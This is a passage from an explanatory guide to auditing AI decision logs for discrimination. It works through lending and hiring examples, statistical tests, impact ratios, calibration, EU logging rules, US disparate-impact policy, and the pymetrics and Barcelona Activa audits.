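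The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case in which an airline had to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. These examples help explain the extra fields, but they can't show how common such failures are. The paper's legal claim also goes further than the wording of Article 12, which mentions neither roles nor handovers. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious, accepting that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty. It finds that Article 14, which requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, is a stronger basis for demanding more.

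A lender could start by recording how long the officer had the file open and which documents they looked at. Officers who know they are being timed may leave files open without reading them, so the reviewer should treat the times as rough evidence.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Fuller logs also put the people in them at greater risk. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that they can expose private records and workers' actions to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. It calls for limits on what logs can be used for, who can see them and how long they can be kept, and for a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. Under EU data-protection law, organisations must also not keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires.

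Datenschutz-Notizen's *AI Logging Under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a legal baseline for data retention. Six months would be far too short for the lender, whose list counts loans that fall three months behind within a year. If the lender deleted each entry after six months, it would lose the records of many decisions before learning how the loans turned out. The purpose of the review gives the lender a reason to keep entries longer, and it should write that reason down.

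The lender also shouldn't let the retention period depend on the decision. Lenders have a reason to keep a borrower's file until the loan ends, but much less reason to keep the file of someone they refused. If the lender deleted refusals sooner, the log would contain mostly approvals after a couple of years, and nobody could calculate an approval rate from it. The lender could keep both kinds of entry for the same length of time, or count the refusals by month, product and group before deleting them.

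The lender can remove names and addresses from the log sooner than the other data, replacing them with a random code for each person and restricting access to the file that links codes to names. A reviewer can then still follow repeat applicants. Deleting data need not break the chain of hashes that protects the log if the chain uses only a hash of each entry and the entry itself is stored elsewhere.

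### Finding out who belongs to which group

To compare groups, the reviewer needs to know who belongs to them, and lenders often don't record this.

| Method | Main source of error |
|---|---|
| Ask applicants | Those who answer may differ from those who don't |
| Link applications to official records | Some people are harder to match, and categories may be out of date |
| Estimate from name and address | The guesses are wrong more often for some people than for others |

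Asking people is usually the best way to record a trait such as ethnicity, which depends partly on how they see themselves, but answers can be missing. In the pymetrics log, race is missing for 59.8% of applicants and gender for 52%. Some of these applicants were never asked, because each employer decides whether pymetrics may collect the information. The missing answers may therefore cluster at particular employers, and results for applicants who did answer may not hold for the rest.

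Official records, such as a population register, include people who would have skipped the question. But matching by name and date of birth tends to fail for people who changed their name when they married, or whose names officials have spelled in several ways, so women and immigrants may go unmatched more often. A register may also list country of birth when the reviewer wants ethnicity.

Estimates of a person's group combine statistics about surnames with statistics about places. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 70% to group A. Suppose also that 2% of the country's group B and 0.5% of its group A live in the applicant's district. Multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for group B and 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for group A. The estimated chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0035), or 63%. This assumes that, within each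 group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

Wrong guesses about applicants' groups often make a gap in approval rates look smaller. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a tenth of the people under each label belong to the other group, the apparent rates will be 58% and 42%. This assumes the mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. The method is most likely to identify members of group B in districts where few people from other groups live. If those districts are poorer and the lender refuses more people there, the estimate can exaggerate the gap. A reviewer can test the guesses on applicants who stated their group, though those applicants may not be typical.

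In the EU, ethnicity and health are among the "special categories" of data with the strictest legal protection, while sex and age are not. A guess about someone's ethnicity probably counts too. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment's Article 4a, in force since July 27, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias. Part of the reason for the extension is that a deployer's own actions can also cause bias.

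To use sensitive data, the lender must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and record why it needs the sensitive data. It must restrict access and reuse, apply safeguards such as pseudonyms, and not share the data with other parties. A lender that hires an outside reviewer may therefore have to run the calculations itself and hand over only the totals. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, so it may have to collect group membership again for the next review.

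## Measuring differences between groups

Once the log has passed its checks and the reviewer knows who belongs to which group, the basic comparison takes a few minutes. In one year, 4,000 people from group A applied for business loans, and the lender approved 2,000. In the same year, 1,000 people from group B applied, and the lender approved 350.

### How large the gap is

A group's selection rate is the number of approvals divided by the number of applicants. The rates are 50% for group A and 35% for group B. Reviewers usually compare them in two ways:

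Selection-rate difference = rate of A − rate of B = 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points

Impact ratio = rate of B / rate of A = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70

The difference can also be expressed as a number of people. Fifteen per cent of 1,000 applicants is 150, so group B is 150 approvals short of parity, where both groups would have the same approval rate. That number measures the gap and isn't a target, since the lender may have good reasons for some of the refusals.

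Under the four-fifths rule in the US employment guidance of 1978, federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is below 0.80 and would have reached it with 50 more approvals in group B. The rule covers employment decisions, so a lender can use it only as a rough guide.

The ratio depends heavily on whether the reviewer counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the lender refuses the second group four times as often. The ratio can also exaggerate a small difference. If an employer hires 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio is 0.50, but the difference is only one percentage point. A reviewer should report the ratio, the difference and the rates themselves.

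With more than two groups, the ratio compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. If that group consists of three applicants who all got loans, its rate is 100% and every other group may seem to do badly.

Equal rates can also be misleading. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to guess each person's group from how much each input contributed to their score. If it guesses better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. The test is strict enough that it would probably flag any lender that considers income if one group earns less, whether or not income predicts repayment.

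### Whether the gap could be luck

Even if a lender treated both groups the same, their approval rates would differ a little from year to year. The two-sample z-test compares the observed gap with the variation to expect from luck:

z = (rate of A − rate of B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p is the approval rate for both groups together (2,350 / 5,000 = 0.47), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. The bottom of the fraction is √(0.47 × 0.53 × 0.00125), or about 0.0176, so z is 0.15 / 0.0176, or about 8.5. If both groups had the same chance of approval, z would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for calling a gap statistically significant. It would be as far from zero as 8.5 in less than one in a trillion samples of this size.

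Even when the log contains every applicant, this test helps the reviewer judge whether the same way of deciding would probably produce a gap with next year's applicants too. The 15-point gap is a fact about that year, whatever z is. The test assumes that the cases are independent, so ten applications from one person would make z too large. A reviewer with person identifiers can avoid this by counting each person once.

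The z-test relies on an approximation that usually fails when the expected number of approvals or refusals in one of the groups is below about five. Fisher's exact test works in those cases because it counts the possibilities directly. Suppose one branch approved 9 of 12 applicants from group A and 1 of 4 from group B. There are 1,820 ways to choose which four of the 16 applicants belong to group B. In 215 of them, group B gets one approval or none, so a result at least this bad for group B would happen by chance about 12% of the time. The z-test gives about 4%, which is far too low.

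The branch has an impact ratio of 0.33, far below four-fifths, but one more approval for group B would double it. Ferrara argues that a fixed cut-off like this gives false alarms in small groups and misses real differences in large ones. For example, if a bank had 100,000 applicants in each group and approved 50% of one and 41% of the other, its ratio of 0.82 would pass the four-fifths rule, even though the second group would have 9,000 fewer approvals.

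Significance alone isn't enough either. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 10.0% and 9.9% give a z of about 2.4, but few people would call that gap large. If only 40 members of group B had applied to the lender and 14 had been approved, the group's approval rate would still be 35%, but z would be only 1.9. A reviewer would then report "no significant difference" mainly because so few members of group B had applied.

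For this reason, the 1978 guidance lets agencies act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and discount a larger one if it is based on small numbers. Ferrara's method uses a test related to the z-test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. It also defines a "no-power zone", in which there is too little data to show unfairness.

A simpler precaution is to report a range. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

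0.15 ± 1.96 × √[(0.50 × 0.50)/4,000 + (0.35 × 0.65)/1,000] = 0.15 ± 0.033

The lender's gap is therefore between about 12 and 18 points, and its impact ratio is between about 0.64 and 0.77. Both ends of the ratio's range are below 0.80, so the gap is large as well as unlikely to be due to chance. However, a reviewer who tests dozens of groups will find some significant gaps by chance.

### Controlling for the wrong variable

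A manager at the lender might object that group B's applicants are mostly new customers, and that a fair comparison would set new customers against new customers. The log allows this:

| Relationship with the bank | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,440 of 2,400 (60%) | 126 of 240 (52.5%) | 0.88 |
| Short | 560 of 1,600 (35%) | 224 of 760 (29.5%) | 0.84 |
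| All applicants | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 |

Both separate ratios pass the four-fifths rule. The overall ratio is lower because the lender approves long-standing customers more often, and they make up 60% of group A's applicants but 24% of group B's.

If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate within each row, group B would have received 410 approvals (0.60 × 240 + 0.35 × 760) instead of 350. So 60 of the 150 missing approvals remain after the manager's adjustment, which accounts for the other 90. The gaps within the rows are also unlikely to be due to chance, with a z of about 2.3 for long relationships and 2.7 for short ones.

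Whether the 90 should count depends on why the lender favours long-standing customers. Length of relationship is one of the model's inputs, and it may be the reason group B does worse. By comparing only people with relationships of similar length, the manager removes the effect of that input. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) repeats Ayres's example from *Griggs*, the Supreme Court case about job criteria that included a high-school diploma. A statistician who compared only Black and white applicants with the same education would have found a smaller gap in hiring. That comparison would have hidden the effect of the diploma rule, which the Court had to judge. A reviewer who compared only people from the same neighbourhood would similarly miss redlining,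 the practice of refusing mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

Leaving variables out can cause the opposite problem. If loan officers consider an applicant's payment history, and payment history differs between the groups but isn't in the log, a reviewer may see discrimination where there is none. This is omitted-variable bias, and Jung and colleagues consider it the norm because nobody can record everything that influences a decision. Omitted variables can also hide discrimination, for instance if the officers read business plans that aren't in the log and group B's plans were better on average.

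A single variable sometimes seems to present both problems. A postcode can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also contain real information about risk. Ayres suggested keeping such variables in the analysis and limiting how much weight they can have. Jung and colleagues point out that any particular limit is hard to defend in practice.

### Comparing people at equal risk

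Jung and colleagues propose using the outcomes to set that limit. In their method, risk-adjusted regression, the reviewer first uses everything known about each applicant, including group membership, to estimate their chance of repaying. The reviewer then compares approval rates between groups for applicants with the same estimated chance. Finally, the reviewer works out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

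For the lender, the second step could use this equation:

log-odds of approval = g(risk) + θ

The log-odds of approval are the natural logarithm of approvals divided by refusals. The function g is a flexible curve describing how approval depends on risk, and θ is an extra amount for group B only. If θ is negative, group B gets fewer approvals than group A at the same risk. Without adjustment for risk, θ would be −0.62 for the business loans, because group A had 2,000 approvals and 2,000 refusals (log-odds of 0) and group B had 350 approvals and 650 refusals (log-odds of −0.62). Differences in risk account for the gap if the adjusted θ is close to zero, and explain almost none of it if θ stays near −0.62.

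Length of relationship now affects the risk estimate only as far as it predicts repayment. If new customers repay as often as old ones with the same income and debts, length of relationship won't change the estimate, and any approvals that group B loses because of it will show up in θ. If new customers default more often, the estimate will reflect that and θ will shrink.

The reviewer shouldn't use the lender's own score as the measure of risk. That score already includes length of relationship, perhaps with too much weight, so adjusting for the score would bring back included-variable bias. The measure of risk also has to cover the outcomes the lender cares about. The lender added length of relationship to reduce fraud, so a reviewer who looked only at ordinary missed payments could wrongly conclude that the input was useless.

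Jung and colleagues tried the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, using details such as the behaviour that officers had recorded. Among people with the same estimated chance, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The gaps were substantially larger than those from a standard regression that controlled for every available variable, so in this case controlling for everything understated the disparity. The result held when the researchers allowed search policies to differ by location, and only a substantial unmeasured factor would overturn it.

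The method is harder to use when outcomes are missing. Police find a weapon only if they search for one, and a lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so estimates for refused applicants depend on assumptions. An alternative is the outcome test, which compares how often approved borrowers in each group repay, but this test also has problems.

### Error rates and what a score means

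Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were right. For that, reviewers use two error rates. With "positive" meaning that the system flags someone as a bad risk, they are:

False positive rate = people flagged who would have done well / all people who would have done well

False negative rate = people not flagged who did badly / all people who did or would have done badly

For a lender, a false positive is a refused applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is a borrower who defaults. Some analysts count approval as the positive result, which swaps the two names, so reviewers need to know which definition each report uses before comparing figures.

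Calibration describes what a score means. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to:

Pr(repays | score, group A) = Pr(repays | score, group B)

To check this, the reviewer sorts borrowers into bands, such as scores from 0.85 to 0.90, and compares how many in each group repaid.

The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was about these measures. ProPublica based its claim of bias on false positive rates, and the developer, Northpointe, based its defence on calibration. Vadlamani and colleagues report that researchers later used an auditing tool called AVOIR to check both claims and confirmed each under its own definition of fairness.

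In an invented example, a tool rates 1,000 people in each of two groups as high or low risk, and each rating means the same level of risk in both groups.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 250 |
| High-risk people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Low-risk people who reoffend | 100 (20%) | 150 (20%) |
| Everyone who reoffends | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
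| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The tool is perfectly calibrated, but someone in group X who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as someone like them in group Y. The reason is that the groups have different base rates, meaning the share of all members who reoffend. The measures are tied together by an equation:

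False positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate)

Here b is the base rate and v is the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. For group X, the false positive rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.75 = 0.33. If two groups have the same v and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exception is a tool that never wrongly flags anyone, because v is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero.

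Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude from this that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. They expect such gaps from any accurate tool when risk is distributed differently in the two groups, and they warn that forcing the rates to match can hurt people. To raise group Y's false positive rate to 33%, the tool would have to rate about 167 of the group's low-risk members as high risk, which wouldn't help anyone in group X.

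Their argument is a persuasive warning against equalising error rates for their own sake. The false positive rate is still useful, though, because it shows which group bears more of the harm from mistakes. A court might respond by collecting better information or making the consequences of a high score less severe, neither of which would require misclassifying anyone.

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that calibration doesn't prove fairness either. A bank might score people only by neighbourhood. If half the residents of one neighbourhood have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half have a 65% chance, everyone there gets a score of 0.80. The score is calibrated if both groups repay equally often there. But with a threshold of 0.85, the bank refuses all the reliable borrowers in the neighbourhood, and if most of them belong to one group, the harm falls mainly on that group. A bank could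 do this deliberately, or a designer could do it accidentally by leaving income out of the model.

A calibration check can still find serious problems. Women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that Wisconsin and some other jurisdictions therefore use separate tools for men and women, even though many people's first idea of a fair system is one that ignores sex.

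All of these measures depend on recording the outcome correctly. Courts know about arrests and convictions, not every crime. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence, the data will exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and a score that looks calibrated may overstate the risk of Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, which researchers believe are less prone to this error. A lender has a similar problem if it informally gives some customers an extra week to pay but reports others as late.

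### Where US policy stands

Federal policy has moved far from the 1978 guidance since Executive Order 14281, the April 2025 order against disparate-impact liability. The order led the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the main federal agency for job discrimination, to stop using disparate impact in their civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

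The four-fifths rule is part of the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They require an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact to show with detailed evidence that the procedure is valid for the job. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejects this approach in its memorandum of June 9, 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office argues that nearly every hiring process affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will use race to even out their numbers. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

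In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the practice caused the gap between groups, and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Under that reading, an impact ratio of 0.70 would do very little to decide a case. But the office still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence that an employer discriminated intentionally, and its opinion doesn't cover disparate impact in age discrimination.

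The EEOC has proposed withdrawing the guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that the change wouldn't affect how other agencies use the guidelines. The guidelines remain in effect until a final rule withdraws them, so employers should check whether one has come out.

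In lending, the consumer bureau's rule against disparate-impact claims also stems from the executive order, among others, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* explains. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never taken this position in the law's nearly 50 years, and that most of the public comments opposed it. Before the National Urban League sued over the rule, two fair-housing and fair-lending groups and two consultancies had sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, as Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports.

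State law can still apply to a lender whatever happens in those cases. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules. The law firm Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* warns that employers still face legal risk despite less federal scrutiny. A company that stopped calculating impact ratios would also find it harder to defend itself later, because it wouldn't learn about a gap until someone sued.

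### Matching the measure to the question

The reviewer should choose the measures when writing the list of expected effects. Otherwise, a lender with a ratio of 0.70 overall and 0.88 among long-standing customers may be tempted to report only the second figure.

| Question | Measure | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the approval rates? | Selection-rate difference | Decisions and group membership |
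| Is the gap large by the usual US yardstick? | Impact ratio, compared with 0.80 | Decisions and group membership |
| How many people does the gap represent? | Approvals short of parity | Decisions and group membership |
| Could the gap be luck? | z-test, or Fisher's exact test for small groups | The same, with each person counted once |
| Do people with equal risk get equal decisions? | Risk-adjusted difference (θ) | Inputs, outcomes and a new estimate of risk |
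| Which group has more of its good applicants refused? | False positive rate | Outcomes for approved applicants and estimates for refused ones |
| In which group does the system miss more bad risks? | False negative rate | Outcomes for approved applicants and estimates for refused ones |
| Does a score mean the same in each group? | Calibration | Scores and outcomes, by group |

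## Choosing the level at which to measure

The lender's business loans have an impact ratio of 0.70, but only 5,000 of the 14,000 applications in its log are for business loans. The other 9,000 are for small loans, which the lender approves more often for group B.

| Product | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small loans | 3,600 of 6,000 (60%) | 1,980 of 3,000 (66%) | 1.10 |
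| Business loans | 2,000 of 4,000 (50%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 5,600 of 10,000 (56.0%) | 2,330 of 4,000 (58.3%) | 1.04 |

A reviewer who pooled the two products would conclude that the lender slightly favours group B. The z-test would support this, since the pooled gap gives a z of about 2.4.

Group B got 180 more small loans than it would have at group A's approval rate, which more than offsets the 150 fewer business loans it got. Small loans, which the lender approves more readily, also made up 75% of group B's applications, against 60% of group A's. People in group B who applied for business loans were still less likely to be approved than those in group A.

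Pooling can also create a gap between groups that doesn't exist within any category. Suppose a lender approves 80% of small loans and 20% of business loans in both groups. If three-quarters of one group apply for small loans and three-quarters of the other for business loans, the overall approval rates will be 65% and 35%, a ratio of 0.54.

The manager's comparison by length of relationship is flawed because it splits the log by one of the lender's reasons for refusing. Splitting by product avoids this flaw, because the product is what the applicant asked for. This reasoning fails if staff steer group B towards small loans, since the product is then partly the lender's choice, so the reviewer should find out who chose the product.

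### The pymetrics log

Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hid large differences in the log of pymetrics, which scores job applicants on online games. The log covers 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics builds a model by comparing how at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role played the games with how random people from its database played. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, who make up 58% of a position's applicants on average. Positions attract an average of 2,404 applications, so employers probably never look at most of the applicants who aren't recommended. The researchers therefore count "do not recommend" as a rejection.

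With all applications pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They flagged a position if a group's impact ratio was below 0.80 and z was at least 1.96, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

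| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Flagged before correction for multiple tests | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Flagged after correction | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to flagged positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

The 10.62% represents 82 of the 772 positions that the researchers could test for Black applicants, out of 1,746 positions in total. Those 82 positions attracted many applicants, so they received about a quarter of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

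Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, illustrates the effect with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so its average looks fair. In the real log, any cancelling was only partial, because Black applicants still had the lowest rate when all positions were pooled. Pooling also averaged the large gaps at some positions with the small gaps at others.

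Grouping similar jobs together could still hide adverse impact in individual positions. In management, for example, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, but 14.7% of the positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with combined ratios below 0.80. Its ratios were 0.65 for Black applicants, based on eight positions, and 0.79 for Asian applicants, based on ten.

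### Correcting for hundreds of tests

At the usual 5% cut-off, 772 tests of unbiased models would produce about 39 significant gaps by chance, though not all of them would also fall below the four-fifths threshold.

The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which starts from each test's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least that large. The reviewer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its place in the list:

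limit for the k-th smallest p-value = 0.05 × k / number of tests

With 772 tests, the limit for the tenth smallest p-value is 0.05 × 10 / 772, or about 0.00065. The reviewer finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of these results should be false alarms.

The correction made the most difference for Hispanic applicants, reducing the number of flagged positions from 46 to 6. But the correction can also discard real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

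The correction doesn't account for missing data, and about 62% of applicants didn't identify themselves as belonging to any of the four groups. The researchers therefore expect that they undercounted both the affected applicants and the positions with adverse impact. That is reasonable for the totals, but the 10.62% figure could be too high or too low, because positions with too little data to test may differ from the rest.

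### Why the earlier checks passed

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, reports a 2021 audit of pymetrics, which found that the company carried out the fairness checks it advertised. Before release, each model had to reach a ratio of 0.80 on a test group, typically more than 10,000 people from the company's database, with equal proportions from each demographic group. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at pymetrics, although the paper states that these four didn't write or change the audit's methods or results.

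A model could pass that test and still have adverse impact in use. Applicants for a particular finance job in London may differ from a balanced sample of everyone who has played the games, and a group's ratio also depends on the threshold. Pymetrics told its auditors that it kept testing models on real applicants after release, but the 2021 audit didn't examine that claim. Nobody has established why the gaps arose. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied the log, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that she guesses behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race.

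### The case for measuring each position

Bommasani and colleagues argue that a figure pooled across 156 employers doesn't describe any employer's hiring. If a system recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still match. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Documentation of impact and validity evidence* (2000) requires employers to keep information on adverse impact "for each job". Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with official guidance on New York City's audit law, which seems to allow auditors to merge data from several employers.

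One objection is that a pymetrics recommendation is only one step in hiring. Under the "bottom line" rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), an employer first looks at the whole selection process for a job, and examines the separate steps if the whole process has an adverse impact. The log doesn't record who was hired, and hiring for some flagged positions may have been balanced. But that wouldn't necessarily protect the employer, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that balanced hiring doesn't excuse a discriminatory test earlier in the process.

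A more technical objection is that the 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so some tests partly repeat one another, and the 82 flagged positions may involve fewer than 82 faulty models. A provider that wants to fix the problem should probably count by model, while an employer or an applicant cares about the position.

The US standard may also not apply to many of these jobs. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The researchers couldn't measure how well the models pick good workers, so they can't say whether any employer broke the law. These objections weaken the legal conclusions much more than the case for looking at each position.

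### Seven stages in Barcelona

The pymetrics log covers a single step of recruitment. Galdón-Clavell followed candidates through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where analysts use a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. The audit used about 497,000 log entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, but much of the process left no record.

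| Stage | What happens | What the agency can't look up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer describes the job and the pay | Whether anyone checked the requirements for bias |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes the vacancy | How that analyst's choices compare with others' |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | Which terms the analyst used |
| 4. Search | TalentClue filters and ranks candidates | Which filters the analyst set (sex and age are available) and how the ranking works |
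| 5. Results | TalentClue displays the matching profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst picks candidates | Why the analyst chose or rejected them |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Much of what happened to the shortlisted candidates |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference isn't statistically significant. The shortlisting rates look different when broken down.

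| Entries | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

The disadvantage is concentrated in full-time and better-paid work. Part of it arises before shortlisting, so a reviewer who looked only at shortlisting would miss that part. The process matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average, a gap that appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12.

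Galdón-Clavell argues from the contrast that the system would have passed an audit of the model's outputs alone. But the hiring figures already include the choices of analysts and employers, so the contrast comes at least as much from splitting the data by pay and hours as from looking beyond the model's outputs. The reassuring overall figure also depends on the hiring stage, where the agency's records are weakest. The overall shortlisting rate for men was 11.89%, higher than in any of the three salary bands, which suggests that many entries had no salary recorded and that those candidates were shortlisted more often.

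The largest group missing from the data is people aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Splitting the log further wouldn't have revealed this, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate. The absence shows up only in a comparison with outside figures. Older people may not have registered, the process may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed their records when preparing the data.

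The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. The fall in the overall rate explains only part of the narrowing, because halving both sexes' rates would still have left a gap of about 3.3 points. An audit of either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other.

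The data can't show whether the candidates, the platform or the analysts caused the differences. They don't include qualifications or work experience, and 24% of the entries don't record gender. Galdón-Clavell also runs Eticas.ai, the auditing firm whose method the study uses, and recommends continuous evaluation with support from independent providers, which could bring such firms business. That is a reason for another team to check the ratios, though it doesn't make them wrong.

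### Choosing the unit

A reviewer should pool cases only when the applicants wanted the same thing and faced the same rules. For the lender, that means analyzing the two products separately, and for an employer, it usually means analyzing one position at a time. A reviewer can also measure outcomes for each person, as Bommasani and colleagues did when they looked for applicants whom the models rejected for every job they applied for.

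When a process has several stages, the reviewer should measure each stage among the people who reached it, and then measure the whole process, because small differences can compound. If a group passes each of three stages at 90% of the other group's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.73, which is below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

Different stages of a decision process can also favour different groups. Laufer, Pierson and Garg, in *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines*, studied more than 100,000 reports of dangerous trees in New York City. At the same estimated risk, the parks department was more likely to inspect trees in poorer neighbourhoods. But after an inspection, it was more likely to order and complete work in richer ones, and did so sooner. These preliminary results concern decisions by people, but the same pattern would occur at a lender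 whose model favours a group and whose loan officers then override it.

Separate figures for each branch are most useful where local staff have discretion. If a lender's officers can override the model, one branch may treat group B much worse than other branches do. Time periods should follow changes in the system or its rules as well as the calendar, because a yearly figure that covers two versions of a model may not be accurate for either.

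Combinations of traits need particular care. In the pymetrics log, 43.84% of applications from Black women and 35.43% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact against their group, compared with 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole. The models recommended Black women slightly more often than Black men (53.0% against 52.0%), so the higher adverse-impact figure does not mean that Black women fared much worse. The figures for both groups are probably high partly because each group is compared with the most successful of a longer list of groups, and the top rate in a longer list tends to be higher, sometimes by luck. Very small groups are harder still to measure. The Barcelona data contain only 285 entries for non-binary candidates, about ten of which led to a shortlisting. Their ratio of 0.295 is a reason to investigate, but a few more shortlistings would change it considerably.

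### What smaller units cost

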